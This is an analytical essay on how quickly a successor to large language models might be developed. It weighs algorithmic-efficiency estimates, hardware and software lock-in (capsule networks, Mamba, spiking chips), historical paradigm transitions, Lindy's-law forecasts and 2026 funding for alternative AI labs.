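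Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had already argued that data was the main source of improvement. If so, it matters a lot whether a successor would depend on data in the same way. Byrnes expects it wouldn't. Its developers could then skip years of collecting and cleaning text, but they couldn't expect an eightfold gain from that work. If a successor did learn from large collections of data, much of the work would be simple trial and error. Greenblatt notes that automated researchers could do it by training models on different data and comparing the results.

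Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design mattered little. As runs get longer and clusters get bigger, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow. Much of the research on model design has gone into preventing these problems. It makes larger runs possible but doesn't reduce the compute that small ones need, so it doesn't show up as a compute-equivalent gain at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. A successor that could train on ten chips might avoid most of this work, but one that needed a large cluster would probably require many such fixes of its own, even if a single idea accounted for most of its efficiency.

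### Evidence that the gains were larger

Mixture-of-experts models may have raised efficiency more than Byrnes or Gundlach and colleagues allowed. They are usually compared with "dense" models, which use all their weights for every piece of text. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and found that the advantage over dense models grows with compute. Their formula predicted an efficiency gain of more than 7 times at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. To test this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion parameters at a time and a dense model with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with less than a seventh of the compute.

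*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) also found that the advantage widens with scale. Forethought reads its results as a gain of about 20 times at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, which is hard to reconcile with a gain of 7 times at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. A theoretical paper, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), suggests that adding more experts sometimes gives mainly a fixed advantage instead of a growing one. The size of the gain is unsettled, but both sets of experiments put it well above 2 times.

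Replacing the assumed factor of 2 with 7 would raise Gundlach and colleagues' total from 3,360 to nearly 12,000 and the scale-dependent share from 88% to about 97%. Their study stops at 2023, though, and some of these designs are newer. The same change would also raise Byrnes's figure for the core algorithm from about 10 to about 20. LLMs would then have made more progress than he thought, but most of the extra gain would come from a single idea that works better in larger models.

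Estimates for recent years are much higher than the 2024 one. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model had fallen. The median across levels of ability was 16 times a year, and the weighted average was 60. Anson Ho's best guess is now about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho also worked on, gives a main estimate of about 6. That estimate assumes the same rate at every scale, because there was too little data to test that assumption.

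If efficiency rose tenfold each year, a thousandfold gap would close in three years, compared with 26 years at Byrnes's rate of 30% a year. But Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could produce tenfold yearly gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, even though their designs are fairly similar. He attributes much of the difference to better data and to ideas whose benefits grew with scale.

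Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can also make progress look faster. DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of the larger BERT and took 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Scher measured how fast others can catch up with abilities that some model already has, and distillation helps a great deal with that. It can't help the first developers of a successor in the same way, because they would have no better model of the same kind to learn from. Once one group had a strong system, though, others might match it quickly with much less compute.

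The older estimates also leave out post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. Epoch AI has estimated that the first reasoning models, which developers trained to think at length before answering, gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from 10 times more compute. The gain came mostly from one idea, which probably depends on scale because reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds. Ho thinks the same training would probably have done little for a model as small as GPT-2.

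Image recognition is a better example of progress without growing scale. OpenAI researchers found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. Larger training runs can't explain this gain, because the researchers held performance fixed and compute went down. The gain is several times larger than Byrnes allows for the core algorithm of LLMs after the transformer. He says this case might count against his view, but that he hasn't checked.

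### Ideas that only work on large computers

An idea that helps large models more than small ones is also easier to discover with large computers. Forethought imagines that nobody had invented the transformer before 2026. With 2026's large computers, even a badly made one would beat an LSTM by a margin that people could hardly miss. In a small experiment, the same transformer might lose to a carefully tuned LSTM, and its inventors might give up.

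Small tests can make a good idea look bad, as they can with mixture-of-experts models. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) compared these with dense models at very small sizes. With 20 million parameters in use, the mixture-of-experts models did worse when trained on the standard amount of text, 400 million tokens, but better when trained on five times as much. A researcher who did only the shorter runs would have rejected one of the most useful ideas in the field. Small tests can also be too encouraging. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, says that many ideas look good in small models and then fail in large ones.

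Davidson is less worried about this, arguing that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that progress has not slowed even though only a few companies can do the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of H100s, far more than most independent researchers have. Leading companies can therefore find ideas that depend on scale without a full-sized run each time, but a start-up or university group might not be able to.

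All of this suggests that progress would slow down if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with a simple formula, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

With T at 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving A further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until there is more compute. A successor that worked like this would advance only as fast as its developers could get more chips, however many good ideas they had.

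Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation of the LLM record. Researchers may have found ideas that suit large computers because their computers kept getting larger and they had little reason to look for others. If compute stayed fixed, they might put the same effort into making small runs more efficient. If a successor took as little compute to train as Byrnes expects, its developers would have many chances to do the same.

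Forethought adds a reason why progress might even be faster than in the past. It says each range of compute has its own pool of possible ideas, which researchers can explore only once they have that much compute. Past progress came from the pools that LLM developers had already reached, so it is weak evidence of how much the next pool contains. Knowing that gains depend on scale should therefore make people less certain about the future rate, which could be higher or lower than the past one.

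How soon a successor's developers could look for scale-dependent ideas depends on how much of the existing computing power its first version would use. If Byrnes is right that training would take about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a data centre like Colossus 2 could do a run 1,000 times larger in less than a day. The developers could start looking as soon as they could rent the chips, while LLM developers had to wait years for computers that much larger. Greenblatt's crude first version would take 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so a run only ten times larger would occupy the same site for almost four months. Developers would have to wait for new data centres to test ideas that needed more compute than that.

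## Software and chips designed for today's models

A developer with thousands of chips may get little work out of them if the chips don't suit the new method or nobody has written fast code for it. The AI industry has built much of its software and hardware around LLMs, so what a successor could reuse depends on what it has in common with them. The table lists resources from most general to most specialised.

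| Existing resource | What a successor must share with LLMs to benefit |
|---|---|
| Data centres, power and networks | It runs on electronic chips. The fast links between chips help only if it can divide its work among many of them. |
| Containers and cloud tools, which package programs and run them on rented computers | It is a computer program. |
| Array libraries such as JAX and PyTorch | It works mainly on large grids of numbers. The libraries' automatic calculation of weight changes helps only if it learns by gradually reducing a measured error. |
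| Low-level routines for transformers | It uses the same operations, such as attention (the step in which each word draws on earlier ones), and arranges its data in the same way. |
| Chips for large matrix multiplications | It spends most of its time multiplying large grids of numbers. |

Even an alternative that still relies on deep learning might not be able to use the low-level routines or run at full speed on the chips, depending on the details of the method.

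### The dispute over inherited tools

In the 2025 forum exchange, Byrnes listed PyTorch and JAX among the resources researchers have now and lacked in 2018. A critic pointed out that PyTorch was first publicly released in January 2017, and that OpenAI built its first GPT model in 2018 with TensorFlow, a library from 2015. Byrnes replied that he meant the tools had improved. PyTorch's compiler, for example, came out in 2023 and makes code run up to twice as fast. He also cited the free software for spreading a training run over many machines, saving its progress and monitoring it, though he said he doesn't do this kind of work himself.

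The commenter titotal compared this to arguing in 2020 that handling the data for LLMs should be instantaneous too, because so much optimisation had gone into Google searches. Byrnes thought the earlier work had helped. Between about 2010 and 2015, companies developed storage formats and software for "big data" and cloud computing. His examples were Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, and Kubernetes, which manages such packages across many computers. Without them, he argued, deep learning researchers would have made slower progress, though he wasn't sure how much slower. He also noted that people use JAX for many calculations unrelated to deep learning.

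In another reply, the writer accepted that Docker and rented computers could help with almost any software, but was much more doubtful that PyTorch could serve ideas outside deep learning. The writer didn't know whether PyTorch could serve unfashionable ideas within deep learning.

These positions differ less than they seem to. Byrnes never claimed that inherited tools would produce a successor instantly, and we can infer little about takeoff speed from a benefit of "more than zero". The size of the benefit matters, and the best measurements of it come from unusual methods within deep learning, the case on which the critic had no opinion.

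### Why an efficient method can run slowly

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves. Training time depends on it as much as on the number of operations:

training time = operations ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Suppose an established method needs 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and reaches 50% utilisation on 100 chips, each with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. It finishes in 2 × 10<sup>5</sup> seconds, or 2.3 days. A new method needs only 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP but reaches 5% utilisation on the same chips, so it also takes 2.3 days. Anyone who compares only the running times will miss that the new method needs a tenth of the computation. If programmers later raise its utilisation to 50%, it will finish in under six hours.

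Slow memory is a common cause of low utilisation, because a chip has to fetch numbers before it can calculate with them. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that an H100 must perform about 295 operations for every byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units busy. Large matrix multiplications can reach this ratio because they use each number many times. A program that performs three operations per byte can't exceed about 1% of the chip's peak speed, however well written. Utilisation also falls when calculations must run in sequence or when chips wait for each other.

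The earlier estimate of $260 million for training Greenblatt's crude first version assumed 40% utilisation. At 5%, the same training would cost $2.1 billion, and at 1% more than $10 billion. The much smaller run that Byrnes expects would rise from $17,000 to about $700,000 at 1%, which a small start-up could still afford. Poor utilisation would therefore be a serious obstacle mainly for a successor that needs a lot of compute.

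A method with low utilisation would also have more room for rapid gains than LLMs have. If it started at 5% utilisation, better code could make it up to 20 times as fast on the same chips.

### The hardware lottery and capsule networks

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't the best idea. Hooker's main example is deep learning. Most of the algorithms it needed existed by the end of the 1980s, but researchers didn't widely accept it until decades later. Ordinary processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications it requires, but graphics processors (GPUs), developed for video games and animation, turned out to be good at them. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with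 two processor cores and four GPUs.

Software mattered too. Until the mid-1990s, most AI students learned LISP and Prolog, programming languages well suited to logical rules but awkward for neural networks. Hooker concedes that nobody can know which ideas would have succeeded on different hardware, and deep learning also lacked large collections of data. But she argues that the problem is getting worse, because chips designed for today's neural networks make it more expensive to try other methods. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion models, which may lose out to transformers because they lack efficient hardware.

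Hooker's recent example is capsule networks, a 2017 design for image recognition in which small groups of units, called capsules, each produce a list of numbers describing a feature of the image. A routing procedure then works out, over several rounds, how much of each capsule's output goes to each capsule in the next layer. *Enabling Highly Efficient Capsule Networks Processing Through A PIM-Based Architecture Design* (2019) measured trained capsule networks on a GPU and found that routing took about 75% of the running time. Processing more images at once, the usual way to keep a GPU busy, did not speed up routing.

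In *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*, Barham and Isard (2019) describe trying to make capsule networks run well. The networks' operations were reasonably efficient on ordinary processors but not on GPUs or Google's AI chips (TPUs). The easiest solution was to use operations that PyTorch and TensorFlow already supported, but this meant copying and rearranging about 100 times more data than necessary. Programs that generate low-level code automatically gave mixed results. One search took about 17 minutes to find a routine faster than hand-tuned code, while another ran for an hour on a standard image operation and was still eight times too slow. Barham and Isard argue that this discourages new research, because engineers keep improving a few large routines and everything else stays slow.

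A student project suggests that some of capsule networks' slowness was easy to fix. In *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, Nair and Jiang (2018) used automatically generated routines and rewrote some inefficient PyTorch code. This made training 2.2 times as fast and running the trained network 3.8 times as fast. But the code generator repeatedly froze on one important layer, and they had to write the training formulas by hand. They also found errors in popular public versions of capsule networks, so some researchers may have been testing a program that was faulty as well as slow. Capsule networks never replaced the standard designs, but we can't tell from these results whether better code would have changed that.

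### State-space models

State-space models had similar problems but overcame many of them. Like an LSTM, such a model keeps a running summary of fixed size, called the state, whereas a transformer looks back at every earlier word. In simplified form, a new input x changes the state h according to

new h = a × old h + b × x

If a and b never change, a mathematical shortcut lets a GPU process the whole text at once. *Mamba* (2023) made a and b depend on the input, so that the model could keep important information and discard the rest. The shortcut then no longer worked, and updating the state one word at a time would have left most of the chip idle.

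The model's developers wrote a custom routine that instead relies on the fact that two steps in a row are equivalent to one step of the same form.

a<sub>2</sub> × (a<sub>1</sub>h + b<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub>) + b<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> = (a<sub>2</sub>a<sub>1</sub>)h + (a<sub>2</sub>b<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub>)

A GPU can combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and get through 1,024 steps in 10 rounds. A routine that does this and keeps the state in the chip's small, fast memory was up to 20 to 40 times as fast as a standard PyTorch version. The paper that reports this speedup has no results for two rival models on longer texts, because without efficient code they ran out of memory or needed an unrealistic amount of computation.

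Five months later, *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) presented Mamba-2, whose core layer was two to eight times as fast because a simpler state update let a GPU do most of the work as matrix multiplications. Lahoti and colleagues report that Mamba-2 gave up some expressive power for speed and simplicity, and fails at some simple tasks that involve keeping track of changing information. The chips had therefore influenced what the model could do as well as how fast it ran. Mamba-3 solved such tracking tasks in March 2026, almost two years after Mamba-2.

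Memory still limits how fast Mamba-2 generates text. It performs only about 2.5 operations per byte of data moved, which limits this step to about 0.8% of an H100's peak speed. *ReplaySSM* (2026) gives lower figures, from 0.63 to 1.25 operations per byte, depending on how precisely the chip stores the numbers. Serving more users at once doesn't help, because each has a separate state. Mamba-3 uses the idle arithmetic units to perform up to four times as many operations per word in about the same time, which improves its answers.

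Training has a similar limit. *Characterizing the Behavior of Training Mamba-based State Space Models on GPUs* (2025) found that matrix multiplication took 62% of the training time in a model that also contained transformer layers, but only 14% in another model. Doubling the speed of matrix multiplication would shorten training by about 31% for the first model and 7% for the second.

Santoni and Thapar (2026), in *Compiler-First State Space Duality and Portable O(1) Autoregressive Caching*, tested how far general tools can replace custom code. They wrote Mamba-2 in plain JAX, with a core of about 60 lines, and left the low-level work to JAX's compiler. The same code ran on Nvidia and Google chips and was competitive for generating text. Training the smallest model on short texts took about a third as long as with the custom routines. Training a model with 780 million parameters on longer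 texts took 3.9 times as long, and larger models did not fit in the chip's memory.

With this compiler, speed also depended on how the program was written. Moving one operation into a loop gave the same output but cut the speed by 82.8%, from 42,631 to 7,330 tokens per second. Someone unaware of this could easily have blamed the slowdown on the model.

This result supports Byrnes's claim in the forum dispute that a general library can handle a new kind of network well, but the critics' doubts hold for large-scale training, which a successor would need most. JAX worked this well partly because Mamba-2 consists mainly of matrix multiplications in a fixed order. The compiler would help less with a method whose next operation depended on the data.

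### Spiking and sparse networks

A successor modelled closely on the brain might differ much more from today's models. In a spiking network, units communicate through brief pulses, as neurons do, and a unit that receives no pulses has little to calculate. GPUs are fastest when they do the same calculation on many numbers at once, so they gain little from inactive units. *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (2026) notes that spiking networks often need more time and energy than ordinary networks on standard GPUs.

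*SymbolicLight V1* (2026) compared a spiking language model of 194 million parameters with a GPT-2 model of about the same size. On the same GPU, the spiking model produced 22.8 tokens per second and GPT-2 produced 91.5. The spiking model also used roughly three times as much energy per token.

In a sparse network, many weights are zero. A program can save arithmetic by skipping them, but it then has to record where the other weights are. In one language model with weights of only three possible values, about 35% of them zero, this would take roughly 7.5 times as much memory as storing every weight, including the zeros.

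That model comes from Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*. The model replaces matrix multiplication with simpler operations such as addition. The team adapted it to Loihi 2, a neuromorphic chip that keeps memory next to its arithmetic units and does most of its work only when signals arrive. The table compares 370-million-parameter models generating text for one user.

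| Model | Chip | Tokens per second | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | H100 | 22.4 | 5.5 joules |
| Without matrix multiplication | H100 | 13.4 | 10.1 joules |
| Without matrix multiplication | Loihi 2 | 41.5 | 0.4 joules |

The new model does worse than the transformer on the H100 but far better on Loihi 2. This is what we would expect from Hooker's argument, but the Loihi figures are preliminary estimates, and an H100 is far more efficient when it serves many users at once, as it normally does. The H100 was also about 13 times as fast as Loihi 2 when the new model read a 16,000-token text. Training is more like reading than generating, since the whole text is available from the start.

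Many other claims about the efficiency of spiking networks have weaker support. *SpikeBill* (Oh and Lee, 2026) surveyed 17 recent papers and found that none had measured energy use on a neuromorphic chip. Most had counted additions and ignored the energy needed to fetch weights, which Oh and Lee put at about 26 times that of an addition. In their simulations, three published models would use at least 10 to 26 times as much energy on Loihi 2 as their papers reported, and 30 to 78 times as much under more typical assumptions. The simulator's estimates are uncertain, since its estimate for one real Loihi 2 program was 11 to 22 times too low.

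Connecting such a chip to other computers can also cancel out its energy savings. *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) found that communicating with SpiNNaker2, another neuromorphic chip, took 10 to 100 times as much energy as the same task on conventional systems.

Brain-inspired models can run reasonably well on ordinary AI chips if they keep enough of an LLM's structure. *SpikingBrain* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model at 23.4% utilisation on chips from the Chinese company MetaX, compared with 25.8% on Nvidia's A800. But the model used attention and other familiar components, and *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026) says the team had to customise its training software and low-level routines for MetaX's chips.

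Byrnes doesn't expect a successor to imitate individual neurons, so the slowness of spiking networks is only indirect evidence against his estimates. It would be stronger evidence if the brain's learning algorithm required the same irregular, scattered calculations.

### How long new code and new chips would take

Writing low-level code would probably delay a successor by weeks or months. Nair and Jiang sped up capsule networks as a student project. Mamba's custom routine appeared with the model, and a much faster redesign followed five months later. A successor's developers could likewise write their most important routines while still testing the method. Making the method work on a large cluster would take longer, especially if the usual ways of dividing a model among chips didn't suit it.

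Compilers can do part of this work. *ScanWeaver* (2026) presents one that generates parallel code for step-by-step updates like Mamba's, though it does not aim to beat the hand-written version. AI coding agents could help more. They can measure each attempt's speed and check its output against a slow but correct program, so a mistake like the loop in Santoni and Thapar's test should be easy to find. A few weeks of work might then take days, though this is a guess. Agents would probably be less useful for an unfamiliar chip with few published examples of good code.

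Chips take much longer to develop than software. Hooker cites a 2019 estimate that a new generation takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop. A new factory cost about $7 billion in 2017, and chips made from new materials may take 10 to 20 years. Manufacturers also want a use that will last more than three years. They would be unlikely to design a chip for a successor until the method had shown good results on existing hardware, which would be difficult if it ran badly there. Developers can test a design on reconfigurable chips, whose circuits they can change after manufacture, but Hooker says programming even simple algorithms on them is slow and painful.

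Existing neuromorphic designs would avoid some of this delay, but there is no existing stock of such chips comparable to that of GPUs. Abreu and colleagues used a system with 32 Loihi 2 chips. The largest network that Oh and Lee simulated had 335 million neurons and needed 1,406 chips. At the same number of neurons per chip, a network with the brain's 85 billion neurons would need about 357,000 chips, even ignoring differences in the number of connections.

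If a successor needed so little compute that it could run at low utilisation, its developers would not have to wait for software or chips designed for it. They could start on GPUs, improve the code within months and move to better chips later. Even a chip ordered as soon as they had shown that the method worked would arrive too late to affect a takeoff that lasted less than two years.

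## How long earlier methods took to go from first paper to wide use

Better code and chips help only once someone has found a method worth the effort. Methods now in wide use took from two and a half to more than forty years to go from first paper to success. Much of that range comes from disagreement about when to start counting.

### Four transitions and what delayed them

| Method | Start | Milestone | Years | Main obstacles |
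|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks for image recognition | Backpropagation, 1970 | AlexNet, 2012 | 42 | Chips and labelled images |
| Chatbots | Transformer, June 2017 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 5.4 | Scale, then a way to make models follow instructions |
| Image generators | First diffusion paper, March 2015 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 7.4 | Poor early images and slow generation |
| Reasoning models | STaR, March 2022 | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | 2.5 | Strong LLMs to start from, and tasks with checkable answers |

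Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, described the calculation behind backpropagation in 1970, and a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular for neural networks. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network trained with backpropagation, won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Training it on 1.2 million labelled photographs took less than a week on two gaming graphics cards. For most of the previous four decades, researchers lacked both the photographs and the cards. Nvidia released its software for general calculation on graphics cards in 2007, and the ImageNet photo collection came out in 2009.

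Scott Alexander attributes most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT to scaling up. That fits the first three years well, which ended with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 in May 2020. OpenAI then spent much of the next two and a half years learning how to turn a text predictor into an assistant. In early 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those from the original GPT-3. More chips would not have produced that training method, and a successor might need a similar step.

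Diffusion models learn to make pictures by training a network to undo random noise that a program has added to images in many small steps. The method attracted little interest for five years, because a rival method made sharper pictures in a single step. In June 2020 a simpler training target produced images good enough to compete, but the network had to run 1,000 times for each picture. Over the next two years, researchers cut the number of steps, worked on compressed images to save computation, and learned to steer the result with text. Chips and data helped, but the main obstacle for the first five years was the lack of a good version of the method.

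Reasoning models came into wide use fastest because they reused the most from earlier work. In STaR, an LLM wrote out its reasoning on practice questions, and the researchers trained it further on the attempts that reached the right answer. Much smaller models would seldom have produced right answers to train on. Four months after o1-preview was released, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model that anyone could download.

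### Forty-one years or seven

Bouchard cited the 41 years between backpropagation and AlexNet, which he dated to 2011, as an example of how long a new idea can take. He also counted 73 years from the first mathematical model of a neural network in 1943 to 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Byrnes counted seven years from the first LLM papers to the models of 2025.

Most of the difference comes from the starting points. LLMs also learn by backpropagation, so by Bouchard's method ChatGPT took 52 years. For image recognition, AlexNet took three years if we count from when the last thing it needed became available, roughly as Byrnes's example does. The end points matter too. By the end of the 1990s, networks trained by backpropagation were reading more than 10% of American cheques, which many people would count as wide use.

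Byrnes accepts that a method needs much more than seven years to get from its first obscure paper to superintelligence. He counts the seven years from the last obscure paper, after which the results are too good to ignore. For diffusion models, that would be the 2020 paper. He adds that the successor to LLMs may already be ten or more years old, with researchers still improving it in obscurity. But nobody can tell which obscure paper is the last one until later, so it is hard to base a forecast on that starting point.

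### What Byrnes's 2018 comparison shows

Byrnes asks the reader to imagine someone in 2018 pointing to a method that consists of a paper or two and that almost nobody takes seriously. This person predicts that within seven years there will be 40,000 papers about it, and companies will have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it. The person also predicts that AI, which can't yet pass an eighth-grade science test, will by then pass doctoral exams in every field and solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Byrnes thinks most listeners would have called this extremely unlikely. Since it happened, he argues, nobody should call similar progress from a future method extremely unlikely without a good reason. He would start near even odds, because some things in AI take less than seven years and others take more.

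The comparison does show that seven years is enough for an enormous amount of progress. Bouchard replied that he already knew this, and that a lot of progress might not be enough to reach AGI. Neither of them thinks LLMs have reached it. Bouchard added that in 2025, most people who expected AGI from LLMs thought it would take another two to seven years. Even if they are right, the total will be 9 to 14 years.

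Byrnes also chose his example knowing how it turned out. Capsule networks appeared in the same year as the transformer and had a more famous co-inventor, Geoffrey Hinton, but they never replaced the standard designs. Someone who picked a promising 2017 paper at random would probably have picked a failure. This objection matters less here because Bouchard's claim was about a method that does eventually lead to AGI, and failed methods are weak evidence of how long a successful one takes.

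A more serious problem is that slow successes are not visible yet. Suppose successful methods take 5, 15 or 40 years to reach wide use, and one of each kind starts every year. Twelve would have started between 2015 and 2018. By the end of 2026, the four fast ones would be in wide use and the other eight would still look like failures. An observer would conclude that success takes five years, when the true average is 20. The table has the same bias, because any method in it that started after 2014 had to spread quickly to be included.

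So the comparison is a good reason to reject "extremely unlikely", but it gives little support for even odds. Bouchard's examples of methods that took a long time to be widely used don't justify his confidence either, because much of the delay before AlexNet came from shortages of chips and data that a successor might not face.

### The schedules of LeCun and Sutton

Bouchard preferred to rely on researchers who have a rival plan and have said how long it might take. In 2024 LeCun expected human-level AI to take at least another decade and probably much longer, which would be at least 12 years after his 2022 plan. Digital Watch's *Human-level AI still a decade away, Meta scientist warns* reports that he thought this because current systems lack real reasoning, memory and planning. But his work began before the plan. LeCun (2026) recalls trying to make networks learn about the world by predicting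 video for at least ten years before text prediction took off. If he started in about 2008, his estimate implies at least 26 years from the start of that work to human-level AI.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, also published a plan in 2022. In 2023 he joined Keen Technologies, the company of the video-game programmer John Carmack, and the Canadian research institute Amii announced that the two were aiming for a "genuine AI prototype by 2030". In 2024 Sutton gave a 25% chance that researchers would "understand intelligence" by 2030, but did not make clear whether that included building AGI. He has also described 2030 as a target he expects to miss.

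Sutton left Keen in July 2026 to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Sutton said that current deep-learning methods need "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking" (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). He is four years into an eight-year schedule and is evidently still looking for some of the main ideas.

These schedules are goals as much as forecasts. LeCun has said people should doubt anyone who promises AGI within ten years, himself included. Bouchard noted that AI researchers have often been too optimistic. In 2016, for example, Hinton predicted that AI would replace radiologists within five years. Byrnes answered with an example of someone who was too pessimistic about his own work. Wilbur Wright once guessed that powered flight was 50 years away, and he flew two years later.

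Byrnes would start LeCun's clock only when the results make preparation look urgent, and he guesses that AGI and superintelligence would then follow within two years. Bouchard correctly objected that how early to prepare is a separate question from how long development takes, and the schedules are relevant to the claim he was defending. For takeoff speed, though, Byrnes's clock is more useful, because a method can stay obscure for decades, and people get no warning from it during that time.

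The four transitions offer some support for a short final stretch. Google was using a network similar to AlexNet to search users' photos by May 2013, less than a year after the contest. Usable image generators came about two years after the 2020 diffusion paper, and ChatGPT came two and a half years after GPT-3. The first reasoning model to attract wide attention was already a product. But each of these transitions ended with something people could use, which is much easier to achieve than superintelligence. If LLMs do lead to AGI, getting there from GPT-3 will have taken more than six years.

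### Estimating the wait for a new idea

None of this tells us when the next big idea will come. In the Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander estimates it with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. Let a be the number of years since the last new paradigm, and L the full length of the gap between that paradigm and the next. If the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap, then a ÷ L is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The wait from now on is longer than t if L is greater than a + t, which means that a ÷ L is less than a ÷ (a + t). Therefore

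chance of waiting longer than t = a ÷ (a + t)

The chance of waiting longer than t is one half at the median, which gives t = a, and three quarters at the 25th percentile, which gives t = a ÷ 3. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the median wait for something equally important is nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. Alexander infers that people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should still take seriously the possibility of getting it by the early 2030s.

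The answer depends heavily on which past advance the next one has to match. The table applies the formula to four dates from Alexander's list of landmarks, but he makes the calculation only for the transformer and deep learning.

| Last comparable advance | Years ago | 25% chance within | Median wait | 25% chance of waiting longer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
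| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

The formula also gives strange results just after a breakthrough. On the day the transformer paper appeared, a was zero, so the formula implied that the next paradigm would arrive at once. In 2009, 42 years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given deep learning only a 2% chance of arriving within a year. The formula works best for someone who knows only how long the wait has been, and people who follow AI know much more.

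Alexander concludes that the rule probably overestimates the wait. New ideas may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but the number of researchers has grown very quickly and AI can increasingly help them. However, he thinks leading companies won't risk much on new paradigms while LLMs keep improving. If LLMs stalled, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies tried the proposals they already had. The wait would then depend mostly on when LLMs stalled and whether one of those proposals worked, and we could infer little about either from the years since 2017.

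The formula covers only the time until the idea appears. If developing it took another five years, as it did from the transformer paper to ChatGPT, the median would rise from 9 years to 14. The chance of finishing within seven years would fall from 44% to 18%, since the idea would have to appear in the first two years. Scaling up might go faster this time, but more than one new idea may be needed.

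### Who is paying for alternatives in late 2026

Bouchard's worry that unusual ideas can't get funding is less justified now than it was in 2025. Most of the figures below come from Transformer. The exact sum for AMI Labs comes from Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), and the details of Oak Lab's funding come from Nichols's *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital* (2026).

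| Company | Approach | Money raised | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | World models | $1.03 billion | Early research, no plans for revenue |
| Ineffable Intelligence (Silver) | Reinforcement learning without human data | Over $1 billion | No product |
| World Labs (Li) | World models | $1 billion | Interactive video scenes |
| Odyssey | World models | $310 million | Models its chief executive compares to GPT-2 |
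| Unreasonable Labs (Cao) | Language models with symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million | Designs for materials |
| Oak Lab (Sutton, Javed) | Agents that never stop learning | Undisclosed | Founded in July 2026 |

The disclosed sums total about $3.4 billion, roughly a tenth of what the New Carlisle data centre cost. Investors are committing trillions of dollars to LLM developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026). Still, $3.4 billion is far more than such projects could expect a few years ago. Keen Technologies began in 2022 with $20 million, according to *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (Amii, 2023).

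The money also buys access to chips. Ineffable will use Nvidia's new Vera Rubin processors through Google's cloud service (Stanciuc, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, 2026). Odyssey's backers include Amazon and the investment arms of the chip makers Nvidia and AMD (The Irish Times, *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world*, 2026). Large AI companies are also looking for alternatives to today's methods. OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new designs.

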